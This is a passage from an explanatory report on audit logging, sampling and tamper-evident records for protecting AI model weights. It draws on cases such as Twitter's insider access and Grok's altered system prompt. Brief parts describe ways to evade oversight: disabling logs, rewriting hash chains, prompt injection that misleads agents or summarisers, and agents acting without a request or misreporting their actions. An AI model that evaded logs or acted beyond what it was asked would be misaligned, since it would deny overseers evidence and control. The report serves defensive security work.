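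Even in large casinos, staff do not watch every screen, and recordings cover what they miss. Trained staff must attend the surveillance room but may leave it empty for up to an hour in any eight for breaks. Casinos must keep the required footage for at least seven days, rising to 15 from 3 April 2027, with 30 days for recordings of detentions and 45 for private gaming salons. Seven days would be short for an AI developer. In the OpenAI case, prosecutors allege that recordings were made throughout September, and staff found the device on the 30th. By then, a seven-day system would have overwritten footage from before about 23 September.

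### Sampling computer records

In large software systems, one request can set off work on thousands of machines. A trace links the records of all that work so engineers can find out what went wrong or why something was slow. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) described how Google did this while keeping, on average, one trace in 1,024.

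Sampling reduced both the delay and the volume of data that request tracing caused at Google. In a web-search cluster, tracing every request raised the average response time by about 16 per cent, while tracing one in 1,024 had no measurable effect. The sampled traces still came to more than a terabyte a day. If they were all collected at the one-in-1,024 rate, tracing every request would have produced roughly a petabyte a day.

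Sigelman and colleagues argued that recording only a small fraction of requests did little harm in busy services, because a pattern worth noticing would recur thousands of times. That is reasonable for detecting a slow database, but not for detecting an employee who copies a checkpoint once. They also found that sampling could miss important events in quieter services, and were introducing a scheme that recorded a larger fraction of requests there.

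OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, guidance from a widely used open-source project for monitoring software, notes that 1 per cent or less of a busy system's traces can often represent the rest accurately. It advises against sampling when a system produces only tens of small traces per second, or when regulations forbid discarding data. Few people should be reading model weights, so this access will usually be rare enough that engineering reasons alone favour recording all of it.

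Engineers can also use tail sampling, which means waiting until a request finishes before deciding whether to keep its trace. They might keep every trace with an error and a small share of the others. For security, this has the same weakness as any trigger, because a successful theft by an authorised person may produce no error. According to OpenTelemetry, an overloaded tail sampler may have to switch to a simpler method, so the selection can become cruder when the system is busiest.

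Suppose someone copies a model in 100 requests, and the logging system keeps each request with a probability of 1 per cent, independently of the others. The chance of keeping none is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of keeping at least one is about 63 per cent. The chance of keeping all 100 is 0.01¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero. Investigators would most likely have one or two requests, or none. They might learn that an account accessed the model, but they couldn't tell whether it took part or all of it.

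Raising the sampling rate doesn't help much, because the system would have to keep 99.99 per cent of all requests to have a 99 per cent chance of keeping all 100. Dapper avoids fragments by using a trace's identification number to decide whether to keep the whole trace. If the 100 requests belong to one trace and the sampling rate is 1 per cent, investigators have a 1 per cent chance of getting the complete sequence and otherwise get nothing.

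### Reviewing a sample of complete records

If a company records every session, it can decide afterwards how many to review. Suppose 20 sessions involve misuse and staff review a random 5 per cent of all sessions. The chance that they select at least one of the 20 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If they recognise the misuse, they can read the rest of that person's sessions and perhaps find the others.

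Reviewers miss some of the misuse they read. If they notice only half of the bad sessions they review, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 40 per cent. If there is only one bad session, even a perfect reviewer has only a 5 per cent chance of seeing it. Sampled review is therefore much better at finding repeated misuse than a single theft.

A company that cannot review every session can improve its chance of detecting serious misuse by reading more of the sessions that could do the most harm. If it has 10,000 internal model sessions a week, 800 of them with a helpful-only model, and its staff can read 500, a uniform random sample has about a 19 per cent chance of including at least one of four bad helpful-only sessions. If the staff instead read a random 400 of the helpful-only sessions and 100 of the others, that chance rises to 94 per cent, but the chance of finding at least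 one of four bad sessions among the others falls from 19 to about 4 per cent. The company should choose this approach only if it thinks the helpful-only sessions are more dangerous, and it should keep reviewing a random sample of every type of session in case it is wrong.

Software can do some of the initial review of recordings. *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that the Centre's AI tool cuts the number of events people must review in nuclear surveillance footage by 98 per cent, while still finding everything that matters. This is the developer's own assessment, so a buyer would want to test the tool with staged removals. A tool that only chooses what people watch does less damage when it is wrong than one that chooses what the camera records. An AI developer would probably see a smaller reduction when reviewing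 computer sessions, because ordinary and improper work may look much more alike than a still storage pond and a moving cask.

### Storage, reviewers' time and privacy

Storage is a stronger reason to sample video than to sample access logs. A camera producing four megabits of video per second would fill about 43 gigabytes a day, and a hundred such cameras would fill about 130 terabytes in 30 days. A 200-kilobyte still picture every five minutes would take about 58 megabytes per camera per day.

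Access records are tiny by comparison. The average record in Dapper's repository took up 426 bytes. At that size, ten million sensitive actions a day would produce about 1.6 terabytes of records a year, and a developer that can store its own checkpoints almost certainly has room for that. Fuller audit records would be several times larger, but the developer should still have room for them.

Reviewer time is usually scarcer than storage. A hundred cameras produce 2,400 hours of footage a day, and watching it all at normal speed would take 300 people working eight hours each. A company that records everything has to rely on random samples, alerts or both, and checking false alerts leaves staff less time to review the samples.

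Privacy is a better reason to record less. If footage is never recorded, it can't leak, and managers can't use it to check how long someone spends at lunch. Sigelman and colleagues left the contents of requests out of Dapper's traces by default, because some engineers with access to the traces weren't authorised to see them. For internal AI models, though, the contents may be the only evidence of misuse, as in the allegation about OpenAI's staff tool. Recording every prompt but reading only 5 per cent protects staff less than recording only 5 per cent, because the company still holds the rest. A reasonable compromise is to record all prompts to the riskiest models and require a second person's approval to open any outside the random sample.

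### Which events to record in full

A developer should record every event of a given kind if one missing record could hide serious harm or prevent investigators from working out what someone took or changed. It can sample events that are numerous, similar and useful only for their average or overall pattern. When in doubt, it should record every event and review only a sample, because it can review more of the records later.

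| Event | What to record | What to review |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, copying or exporting weights and checkpoints | Every event, with the amount of data | All exports; unusual reads; a random sample of the rest |
| Changes to permissions or logging settings | Every event | All of them, by someone other than the person who made the change |
| Changes to training data, code or graders | Every event, with old and new versions | All changes to graders; a sample of routine changes |
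| Prompts to helpful-only models | Every prompt and answer | A large random share, plus alerts |
| Prompts to ordinary internal models | Every session; full contents where privacy rules allow | A small random share, plus alerts |
| Work at racks and drive cabinets | Continuous video, or pictures at no more than half the shortest removal time | Footage around each door opening; random periods |
| Speed and errors of routine computing jobs | A sample of whole traces | Averages and trends |

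Network traffic needs both continuous and sampled recording. A company may be unable to store every packet, the small unit in which networks carry data, but it can record the sender, destination and total size of every transfer and keep only a sample of the packets. If it keeps one packet in 1,000, a terabyte sent in 1,500-byte packets would leave around 670,000 in the sample, more than enough to show a huge transfer. A 10-kilobyte document describing a new training method would fit into seven packets, and the chance of keeping even one of those is about 0.7 per cent. Packet sampling can therefore help detect the theft of weights, but to protect algorithmic secrets the company needs to record each time someone opens or sends a document containing them.

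## What an audit record should contain

Even if a company logs every copy of a checkpoint, investigators can't tell from entries with only an account name, a file name and a time which person used the account, where the copy went, whether the copying finished or whether anyone approved it. The designers of a logging system can avoid this by listing the questions investigators would ask after an incident and including a field for the answer to each one.

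### Questions and fields

Three controls in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, deal with what to record. Under AU-2, an organisation must choose which events to log and explain why that choice is adequate for later investigations. AU-3 lists what each record must establish, and AU-12 requires the organisation's systems to generate the records. The table compares investigators' questions with AU-3's requirements.

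| Question | Field | Does AU-3 require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Who did it? | Person, by permanent staff number | Yes |
| On which machine? | Device | Partly, as the source of the event |
| What else did they do in that sitting? | Session number | No |
| What did they do? | Action, with the full command | Type of event only |
| To what? | Object and exact version | Object, but not version |
| When? | Start and end, in universal time | Yes, but not both times |
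| From where, and to where? | Origin and destination | Yes |
| Why? | Stated purpose, linked to a work ticket | No |
| Who agreed to it? | Approver, and time of approval | No |
| Did it work? | Result, including refusals | Yes |
| How much? | Volume of data | No |

An optional extension of AU-3 lets organisations add their own fields. NIST advises restraint, because extra information can mislead investigators, make important entries harder to find and intrude on privacy. A developer should be able to say which question each added field would help investigators answer.

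The record should include a hash of any file that somebody copies, because a name like "latest checkpoint" may refer to different contents every hour. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from the file's contents, and it changes if any part of them changes. To record the purpose, a link to a work ticket is better than a free-text box, where people will soon just type "testing". Investigators can check whether the ticket existed before the file was copied and whether the job needed that file.

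NIST gives the example of an organisation that can log every file access but does so only in specific circumstances, to avoid slowing its systems. A developer should always log every access to weights and checkpoints.

### What Twitter's access records showed

A US case against former Twitter employees shows how much a single field in an audit record can matter. In *Criminal Complaint*, an FBI affidavit from November 2019, Letitia Wu alleged that an engineer named Ali Alzabarah viewed the private data of more than 6,000 Twitter users in 2015 while in contact with a Saudi official. His job, keeping the site running, gave him no reason to open individual accounts.

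On 6 June 2015, according to Wu, Alzabarah viewed the email and internet addresses of four accounts between about 19:20 and 19:50 universal time. The official saved a note about the same four accounts later that day. Twitter had lawfully given Saudi authorities data on two of them after emergency requests, but those disclosures could not explain everything in the note. It gave one user's last login as 16:57 that day, about 40 hours after Twitter had answered the request for that account and less than two and a half hours before Alzabarah looked. For two of the other accounts, Twitter had no record of any request in that period. Investigators could make this comparison because they knew which accounts he had opened and when, whereas a record showing only that he had logged in to the tool that day would have been almost useless.

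The volume field would have helped with another episode. On 14 June, Alzabarah allegedly accessed the data of about 5,502 users in just over eleven and a half hours, an average of one every 7.6 seconds. He is unlikely to have done that by hand, but the complaint says only that he was "possibly using bulk searches". A record of each search and the number of accounts it returned would have shown whether he was. An optional extension of AU-12 covers this by recording the terms people use to search personal data.

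The complaint also repeatedly describes what an employee "was able to view". A Twitter security engineer told the FBI that what an employee could view depended on the employee's access level and on what the user had provided. If a tool shows different details to different staff, its records should list the details the tool displayed.

Alzabarah allegedly continued to access accounts in July while on approved leave in Saudi Arabia. Such access is easy to notice if the company can compare the origin field with leave records. When Twitter confronted him in December, he admitted viewing the data without authorisation but said he had been curious. A tool that required a work ticket first would have forced him to stop or give a false reason, which investigators could have checked against his work.

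### Events in AI development

The examples in AU-2, such as password changes, failed logins and the use of administrator privileges, apply to almost any company. An AI developer also has to log events that a general-purpose system may not classify as important.

Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in the NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, explain that the object storage common in AI data centres has only two basic operations, PUT (write) and GET (read). A GET looks much the same whether a training job is resuming after a fault or an engineer is copying the weights. Hardware in the largest data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so there may be many innocent reads. The record therefore needs the job or person behind each read, the training run and step that produced the checkpoint, the destination and the number of bytes. If somebody converts or compresses the copy, the company should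 link the new file to the original, because its name, size and hash will all differ.

When someone starts a training job, including fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), the company should record the versions of the code and datasets, the starting checkpoint, the settings, the machines and where the job saves its results. The list of machines also helps in investigating suspected sabotage. Guo and Tomlinson warn that defective chips can produce wrong results without reporting an error, so a faulty chip, rather than an employee, may be the reason a model comes out worse than expected. Investigators can check whether the problem occurs on one particular machine or with one person's changes.

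For a query to a helpful-only model, the record should include the model version, the settings, any standing instructions, and both the prompt and the answer. It should also include the amount of text the model produced, which could help reveal distillation, in which an attacker collects a model's answers in bulk and trains a cheaper imitation on them. Guo and Tomlinson present distillation as a threat from outside customers, but staff could do the same with an unreleased model, and each query might look harmless by itself.

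The record of a change to a filter, training dataset or evaluation result should include the old and new versions, the author, the reason and the approver. Developers should also keep the model's original answers to an evaluation and the version of the grader, so that someone can repeat the scoring. If a reviewer corrects a score by hand, the old score should stay in the record. Guo and Tomlinson want operators to track training data from its arrival to its eventual influence on the weights, and concede that this is a considerable engineering challenge. Tracing influence inside a model is much harder than logging, but a developer can start by recording which version of each dataset went into which training run.

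A record of granted access should state the kind of access, who granted it, to whom, for what purpose and until when. Delaney and colleagues distinguish between using models, fine-tuning them and accessing their weights, including the weights of retired models that are still highly capable. The expiry date is easy to forget. Twitter's engineer told the FBI that Alzabarah may have kept "grandfathered" access to the viewing tool under older permissions. A log of grants would reveal this only if it also recorded removals and periodic checks of who still had access.

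When data leave the protected network, the company should record the sender, recipient, files, volume and approver, and whether the recipient confirmed that everything arrived. It should identify the files before encrypting them, because network monitoring can't read their contents afterwards. It should also log refused transfers, since a record of someone trying three destinations before one works is useful evidence.

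### The changes to Grok's system prompt

A system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot before each conversation. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, repeatedly brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about something else. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt and did not say what happened to the staff involved. TechCentral's *Grok's South Africa blunder raises alarms over chatbot oversight* (2025) quotes xAI's admission that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented".

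If a company's review tool keeps the only record of prompt changes, a change that bypasses the tool leaves no entry. The servers that run the chatbot should therefore make their own record each time they load a prompt, including its hash, the time and the account that installed it. The company can then compare the prompts in use with those it has approved. The servers should record filters in the same way, since the filter in operation may differ from the approved version in the repository.

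According to IT-Online, xAI's response was to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers. Publication lets outsiders inspect the wording, but they would still have to trust that Grok was using the published version, and they couldn't see who wrote or approved a change. Those details matter more if the problem recurs, and TechYes reports that xAI had previously blamed an unnamed former OpenAI employee for a similar incident.

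The company also needs to know which conversations took place under the altered prompt. If each conversation's record includes the prompt's hash, staff can find the affected ones with a simple search. If they know only when the prompt changed, they might miscount, because a large service can take a while to update all its servers.

### Full text, hashes or summaries

A developer that logs users' prompts and the model's responses can store the full text, a summary, or only a hash. Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging both to detect suspicious activity, but they don't specify which form to store.

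The full text of prompts and responses is the best evidence a record can contain, but also the most dangerous to hold. It lets investigators see what somebody asked for and search for new warning signs years later. Storing it also creates a large collection of research secrets, private remarks and, with helpful-only models, answers that might help someone build a weapon. NIST warns that audit trails containing people's inputs can expose personal information.

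A SHA-256 hash takes up only 32 bytes. If investigators find a suspicious document on an employee's laptop, they can calculate its hash and check whether the employee entered exactly that text, but the check fails if even a comma is different. Hashes alone would be little use in the OpenAI case, where prosecutors rely on what Alfozan allegedly asked an internal tool. Hashes also don't fully protect privacy, because someone with a list of likely questions can hash each one and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation stops anyone without the key from doing this.

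Summaries are quick to read and reveal less about staff, but they lose the exact wording, and a model that writes them can make mistakes. A prompt may also contain instructions that mislead the summarising model, a form of prompt injection, in which text that a model reads as data changes its behaviour. Summaries are therefore a reasonable aid for reviewers but weak as the only record.

For helpful-only models and agents that can reach sensitive systems, the developer should keep the full text in a separate, tightly restricted store. The ordinary audit record can hold the hash and a reference to the text. For less dangerous models, the developer could delete the text sooner and keep the hash to verify any copy produced later.

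Full storage takes more space for agents because they often send their whole history back to the model at every step. If an agent takes 200 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, storing the whole history each time takes 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200), or 40.2 million tokens, which is about 160 megabytes at four bytes per token. Storing each new piece once takes 400,000 tokens, or 1.6 megabytes. The developer can save only the new pieces without losing information if it also records which of them the model received at each step and notes any that the agent dropped or shortened.

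### When an AI agent acts

An employee can set off hundreds of actions with one sentence to an AI agent. Guo and Tomlinson argue that agents are insiders too because they act autonomously. NIST's older catalogue already allows for this general kind of program. Its control AU-10 calls for proof that a person, or a process acting for that person, took a given action.

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a model has become worse at arithmetic. The agent starts a sub-agent to compare two checkpoints, and the sub-agent calls a storage tool that reads both files. Investigators who start from the storage log need to be able to trace the read back through the sub-agent and the agent to the researcher.

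If every agent uses the same service account (an account for programs rather than for a person), the storage log will contain only that account's name, so investigators can't tell from it which agent read a file. They could try to match the times with the agents' own logs. But if the account reads 1,200 files an hour and the two systems' clocks may differ by 30 seconds in either direction, each action will have about 20 possible matches.

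Shared accounts can hide who took an action. CSF Tools' *03.03.02* reproduces an earlier NIST requirement that companies be able to trace actions to individual users, and AU-3's optional extension suggests recording the individuals behind a group account. A person's identity can also be lost when a request passes between companies. NIST notes that often only the first system records who made a request, while later systems record only that it came from somebody authorised. If a developer rents its cluster, the cloud company's log may therefore name the developer but not the person there who made the request. NIST has an optional control for passing that person's identity between companies.

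Each agent and sub-agent should have its own short-lived credential listing the person who started the work, the agent's parent, the permitted actions and the expiry time. The storage system checks the credential and copies these details into the audit record. The company's identity system has to issue the credential, because an agent might fill in the wrong name by mistake or after reading a malicious instruction. Each record also includes its own number and the number of the action that caused it, so investigators can work backwards one step at a time.

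A sub-agent shouldn't have more access than its parent. Delaney and colleagues ask developers to report whether their models can increase their own access without human involvement. If an agent obtains new permissions, the company should log this as a grant of access and name the person who approved it. An agent that runs every night also needs a named owner, and the company has to update that name when the owner leaves.

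The record should contain the person's request, the material the agent read and every tool call with its result, because the person who started an agent may not have intended what it did. Nobody at OpenAI asked its models to break into Hugging Face, for example. If an agent makes an unauthorised copy because a person asked for it, that person is the obvious suspect. If the request was ordinary but a document told the agent to make the copy, investigators should find out who wrote or edited that document. If neither contains such an instruction, the agent may have chosen the action itself. The agent's explanation can provide leads, but it is weaker evidence than the tool calls because it may not match what the agent did.

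### A sample record of a checkpoint copy

For example, an engineer might ask an agent to copy a checkpoint to another cluster for safety testing, and the agent might give the job to a sub-agent.

| Field | Entry | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 84,201,775 | Lets other records refer to this one |
| Caused by | Record 84,201,690 | Leads back to the start of the sub-agent |
| Event type | Checkpoint copy | Distinguishes a copy from a training job's routine read |
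| Start and end | 12 March 2026, 14:02:11.482 to 14:16:31.097 UTC | Allows comparison with cameras, doors and other logs |
| Person | Staff number 20418 | Identifies who started the work, even after a change of name |
| Agent and sub-agent | A-5591; A-5591-2 | Identifies the programs that acted for the person |
| Session | S-88213; security key checked at 13:47 UTC | Links everything from one login and shows how the person proved their identity |
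| Device | Company laptop LT-3307 | Shows whether the request came from the person's usual machine |
| Origin | San Francisco office, second floor | Can be checked against badge records |
| Command | Full text, including all options | Shows exactly what the sub-agent asked the tool to do |
| Object | Training run R-112, step 480,000 | Identifies the checkpoint and its place in training |
| Version | Hash beginning 9c41e07b | Shows which contents the sub-agent copied, whatever the file's name |
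| From and to | Training store; safety-testing store | Shows whether the copy stayed inside the protected network |
| Stated purpose | Ticket EV-2207, testing before release | Gives a reason that investigators can check |
| Approver | Staff number 11876, at 13:55 UTC, for one copy | Shows who agreed, when, and to how much |
| Rule applied | Weight-copy policy, version 12 | Explains why the system allowed the action |
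| Result | Complete; hashes match | Shows that the copy worked and is identical |
| Volume | 2.00 TB read; 2.00 TB written | Can reveal an extra or partial copy |
| New copy | C-9034; delete by 19 March | Gives the copy its own identity and an end date |

If the system had read 4.00 terabytes and written only 2.00, the extra 2.00 terabytes read might be from a harmless retry or a second copy sent somewhere else. An investigator would look for another record with the same parent. The approver agreed to one copy, so a second complete copy would be unauthorised even under the same ticket.

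The storage system can measure the volume, times and hash itself, but it cannot verify the purpose the engineer gives. The staff number is only as reliable as the login behind it. The company should mark which fields a system measured and which a person supplied, because investigators will need to check what people supplied against other evidence. The deletion date is only a plan until the testing store records the deletion of copy C-9034.

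## Protecting and keeping the records

An audit record is only useful as evidence if the person it incriminates can't change or delete it. This is hard to arrange because the people who could do the most damage to an AI cluster often run its logs too. In the data-centre design that Guo and Tomlinson describe, administrators configure the machines, manage accounts and run the auditing from a single management zone. An administrator who copied a checkpoint, or an intruder who did so with that administrator's password, might be able to use the same access to delete the record.

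The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a guide to logging in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, CISA wants organisations to treat their logging systems as security-critical and protect them, because an attacker who controls a logging system can hide an intrusion and corrupt the evidence.

### From the source to the reader

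When someone copies a checkpoint, the storage system should immediately send the audit record to a collector, a separate machine run by different people. If the record stays on the storage system, that system's administrators may be able to edit it. OMB's *Improving the Federal Government’s Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (2021), a White House budget office memorandum known as M-21-31, told federal agencies to send records this way in near real time and to encrypt them in transit. The memorandum is no longer in force, but its list of protections is still a good checklist.

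The connection to the collector can fail, so the source should keep each record until the collector confirms receipt. The source should also number its records. If the collector receives record 5,001 and then 5,003, it can request 5,002.

Even without tampering, the collector can damage evidence by dropping fields that its software doesn't recognise or reducing a thousand records to one summary. CISA warns against keeping an analysis platform's processed copy as the only long-term record. The collector should save the original records before making any shorter versions the analysts want.

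The collector sends the record to write-once storage, which blocks changes and deletions until a set date. Amazon's cloud security guidance, the *AWS PCI DSS Security Maturity Model*, recommends keeping this storage in a separate account, with restricted access even for the rest of the organisation. Write-once storage also preserves any false record it receives, so the record has to arrive before anyone can tamper with it. If software enforces the lock, someone with physical access to the disks may still be able to destroy them, so the company needs a second copy in another building.

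Finally, investigators must be able to find the records they need. CISA's guide, quoted in Federal News Network's *CISA wants agencies to maximize 'insight' from cyber data logging* (2026), points out that keeping data is not enough if staff can't search it in the time they have. An archive that takes three days to restore is adequate for a court case, but too slow to help stop someone who is still copying files.

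### Hash chains and changing keys

A hash chain makes later changes to a log detectable. Each record gets a fingerprint calculated from its own contents and the previous record's fingerprint. A simplified version could multiply the previous fingerprint by 3, add the number in the new record, and keep the last two digits. Starting from 0, records containing 12, 40 and 7 produce the fingerprints 12, 76 and 35. If somebody changes the 40 to a 4, the fingerprints become 12, 40 and 27. Anyone who wrote down the original 35 can tell that the log has changed.

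Someone could easily cheat this toy formula by changing two records so that the changes cancel out. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find different contents with the same fingerprint. But an administrator who controls the whole log can still change a record and recalculate every fingerprint after it. To detect that, the company needs either a copy of a later fingerprint kept where the administrator can't change it, or fingerprints calculated with a secret that the administrator doesn't have.

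Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, use a secret key that changes after every record. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere both start with the same key, K(1). For record n, the logging machine calculates

F(n) = hash(F(n − 1), record n)

S(n) = MAC(K(n), F(n))

K(n + 1) = hash(K(n))

F is the fingerprint in the chain. S is a seal, a message authentication code (MAC) that only someone with the key can produce. After sealing the record, the machine calculates the next key and erases the old one.

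If an intruder takes over the machine just after record 500, they get K(501) and can calculate all later keys from it. They can't recover K(500) or any earlier key, because a hash can't be run backwards, so they can't alter record 480 and give it a valid seal. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee called this property forward integrity. The trusted machine still has K(1), so it can calculate every key and check the whole log.

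From record 501 onwards, the intruder can write anything. The intruder could also delete records 481 to 500 but could not replace them, because their keys no longer exist. A log that stops at record 480 might just mean the machine crashed, so Schneier and Kelsey add a special closing record to every properly finished log. They say that cryptography can only detect deletion, and that preventing it requires something physical, such as a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

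Schneier and Kelsey say the logging machine can simply encrypt each record and send it to the trusted machine if the two always have a fast, reliable connection. Servers in an AI cluster usually do, so a changing key is most useful for laptops, equipment at remote sites and during network failures. The company must also keep K(1) secret, since anyone who has it can forge the entire log.

### Merkle trees

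Checking a record in a hash chain is slow because the auditor has to work through every record between it and the latest trusted fingerprint. A Merkle tree arranges the hashes so that the auditor needs very few of them.

In a log of eight records, for example, the logging system hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then one. The last hash is the root, and a change to any record changes it. To prove that record 3 is in the log, the system gives the auditor that record and three hashes: one for record 4, one covering records 1 and 2, and one covering records 5 to 8. The auditor combines them in order and checks that the result matches the root.

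Proving that one record is in a log of eight takes three hashes, because 2³ = 8. Each doubling of the log adds one more hash, so a log of a billion records takes 30, since 2³⁰ is just over a billion. At 32 bytes each, those hashes total 960 bytes.

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) tested a log of 80 million events. Their proofs took about 3 kilobytes, whereas they estimated that a hash chain might need 800 megabytes for the same proof. Their prototype could add 1,750 events per second on one processor core. Ten million sensitive actions a day, the figure used earlier for an AI developer, would average only 116 per second.

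Their main advance was an efficient way to prove that today's log still contains yesterday's records unchanged. Suppose the log had four records yesterday and has eight today. Yesterday's root covers records 1 to 4, so it should equal the hash of the left half of today's tree. The system supplies the hash covering records 5 to 8, and the auditor combines it with yesterday's root and compares the result with today's root, without needing to see any of the records. If somebody altered record 2 overnight, the two won't match.

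This works only if somebody outside the logging team keeps the old roots and makes the comparison. A dishonest logging system could also show different versions of the log to different auditors, so the auditors have to compare their roots. Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible. An AI developer could send a new root every minute to its internal auditors and to an outside firm. A root is only 32 bytes, and sending it out poses little risk because it reveals practically nothing about the records. Outsiders already use Merkle trees to check some public logs. *Auditable logs?* (Nordberg, 2014) gives the example of Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

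### False and missing records

Hash chains, changing keys and Merkle trees can reveal only changes made to a record after it enters the log. If an administrator turns off logging before copying a checkpoint, the log has no record of the copying and every proof still succeeds. If an engineer gives "safety testing" as the reason for a theft, the tree preserves the false reason. In a message quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), Kelsey acknowledged that cryptographic logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them.

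To find false or missing records, a company needs evidence from a second system that someone else controls. For example, if the network equipment recorded two terabytes leaving the checkpoint store at 14:02 but the store has no record of a copy, someone should investigate. A hash chain would stop anyone from secretly changing one record later to match the other, but it wouldn't make either record more accurate.

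### Separate administrators

The simplest protection against administrators is to divide their work. Cluster administrators can let their machines send records to the collector, but should not be able to change or delete the records there. The logging team can search the records but can't shorten the lock on the archive. Somebody outside both teams, perhaps in internal audit, approves changes to the lock and keeps the Merkle roots. Removing a record without leaving evidence would then take several people.

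OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), the memorandum that replaced M-21-31, includes similar measures at its highest maturity level. It calls for "just in time" access, which staff get only when they need it, and for two approvals before an agency disposes of old logs. A small developer may not have enough staff for three separate teams, but it could pay an outside firm to hold the archive, provided the firm gets only encrypted records and someone else has the keys.

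The company should also record who reads the logs and what they search for. M-21-31 required agencies to document views of log files and regularly review the results. An insider who can search the logs may learn that an investigation has started or which decoy files the security team is watching. Custodians may also look up colleagues out of curiosity. The company should keep these access records in a store that the logging team can't alter.

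Encryption can limit what each reader sees. In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the key that encrypts a record depends partly on the record's type. For example, the trusted machine can give a reviewer the keys to records of checkpoint copies but not to records of prompts. Because the fingerprints are calculated from the encrypted text, an auditor who cannot read a record can still check that nobody has changed it.

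If the company loses the keys to its encrypted records, it loses the evidence too, so it should keep spare copies that two people must unlock together. Using a separate key for each set of prompts makes it easier to delete private material from write-once storage. To remove a set of prompts, the company destroys every copy of their key. The encrypted text stays in the archive and the Merkle proofs still work, but nobody can read the prompts.

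### Clocks and silent machines

Investigators can't put events in order if the machines' clocks disagree. M-21-31 required timestamps to the millisecond and directed agencies to set their clocks by GPS, or by NIST's authenticated time service if they couldn't use GPS. It allowed public time servers without authentication only as a last resort. The 2026 memorandum is less specific but still requires agencies to synchronise their clocks to a traceable source.

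The collector can help reveal clock errors by adding its own time to each record. If a record is stamped 14:02:11 and arrives at 14:02:13, the two-second difference is probably transmission time. A record that arrives ten minutes after its timestamp could come from a machine with a slow clock or have waited in a queue, so the collector should check the machine's current time. If a record's arrival time is earlier than its timestamp, at least one clock is wrong.

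M-21-31 also required near-real-time alerts when logging stopped unexpectedly. A simple method is for every machine to send a short "still running" record each minute, with an alarm after three minutes without one. In a large cluster, hardware may fail every day, and many of the alarms will be due to these failures. The collector can identify them by checking the system that assigns training jobs to see whether the machine is still working. If it isn't, it has probably failed. A machine that is still working but no longer logging needs immediate attention.

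A machine may also keep sending these minute-by-minute records after it has stopped logging anything important. To test for this, the security team can read a dummy checkpoint every hour and confirm that the right audit record reaches the archive. If it doesn't, the team should raise an alarm.

The company must decide which work can continue while logging is down. The checkpoint store should block all exports until it can record them, because an unrecorded export could be a theft and waiting does little harm. Stopping every training job would be expensive, so routine reads by those jobs could continue for a while, with the store saving the records locally and sending them when the connection returns.

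### How long to keep records

US rules on keeping logs vary a good deal, and the federal government has recently shortened its own.

| Rule | Quickly available | Total time kept |
|---|---|---|
| M-21-31, priority federal logs (rescinded 22 May 2026) | 12 months | 30 months |
| M-26-14, the 2026 federal replacement | 6 months | 12 months |
| PCI DSS 10.5.1, systems handling payment cards | 3 months | 12 months |
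| SEC Rule 17a-4, brokers' business records | First 2 years | 3 or 6 years, depending on the record |

Mondaq's *OMB Overhauls Federal Cyber Logging Requirements, Providing Clarity For Private Sector* reports that memorandum M-21-31 required agencies to keep logs for 12 months in active storage and 18 months in slower "cold" storage. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office found that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the deadline for reaching the memorandum's top logging level. OMB now says that keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

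The new memorandum isn't entirely consistent about how long logs must be searchable. Its baseline requires six months, but its "Advanced" level, which agencies must reach within 320 days of CISA's guide, requires only three, and the level above that requires six.

The payment-card rule, as reproduced in WithPCI's *10.5.1 Retain audit log history for at least 12 months*, also sets a 12-month total. The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 10.5.1* explains that intrusions often go undetected for a long time. SEC Rule 17a-4 has a different purpose, which is to let regulators inspect brokers' business records, such as trades and messages. Since 2022, brokers have been able to use either write-once storage or a system that keeps a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion. None of these rules was written to address the theft of model weights.

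A developer should keep records for as long as misuse could go undiscovered, plus the time an insider might spend preparing. If an engineer explores the checkpoint store for three months before copying a model, and the company discovers the copying 11 months after it happened, the company needs 14 months of records to see all of the activity. With 12 months of records, it would see the copying but only the last month of preparation.

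The delay between a theft and its discovery varies, so the company has to decide how often it can accept losing the evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the thefts still hidden are discovered every six months. A company that deletes its records after 12 months would lose the evidence of a quarter of thefts before discovering them, while one that waits 30 months would lose the evidence of about 3 per cent. The public cases at AI developers are too few to show what the real delays are. In the Twitter case, the alleged bulk viewing took place in June 2015 and the company confronted Alzabarah in December, so a six-month limit would have left little margin. After an intrusion in 2023, Microsoft no longer had logs that might have shown how the attackers got a crucial key.

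Five years seems a reasonable time to keep records of access to weights, exports and permission changes. The company should keep records of changes to training data and code for as long as it uses any model that those changes could have affected, because sabotage may take years to notice. It can delete most prompts and video much sooner. Whatever the normal retention period, the company must be able to suspend deletion as soon as it suspects misuse.

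If records in a tamper-evident log have different retention periods, legitimately deleting the expired ones might look like tampering. With Crosby and Wallach's tree, an operator can label records by type and age, delete the expired ones and prove that no others were deleted.

### Storage for an invented developer

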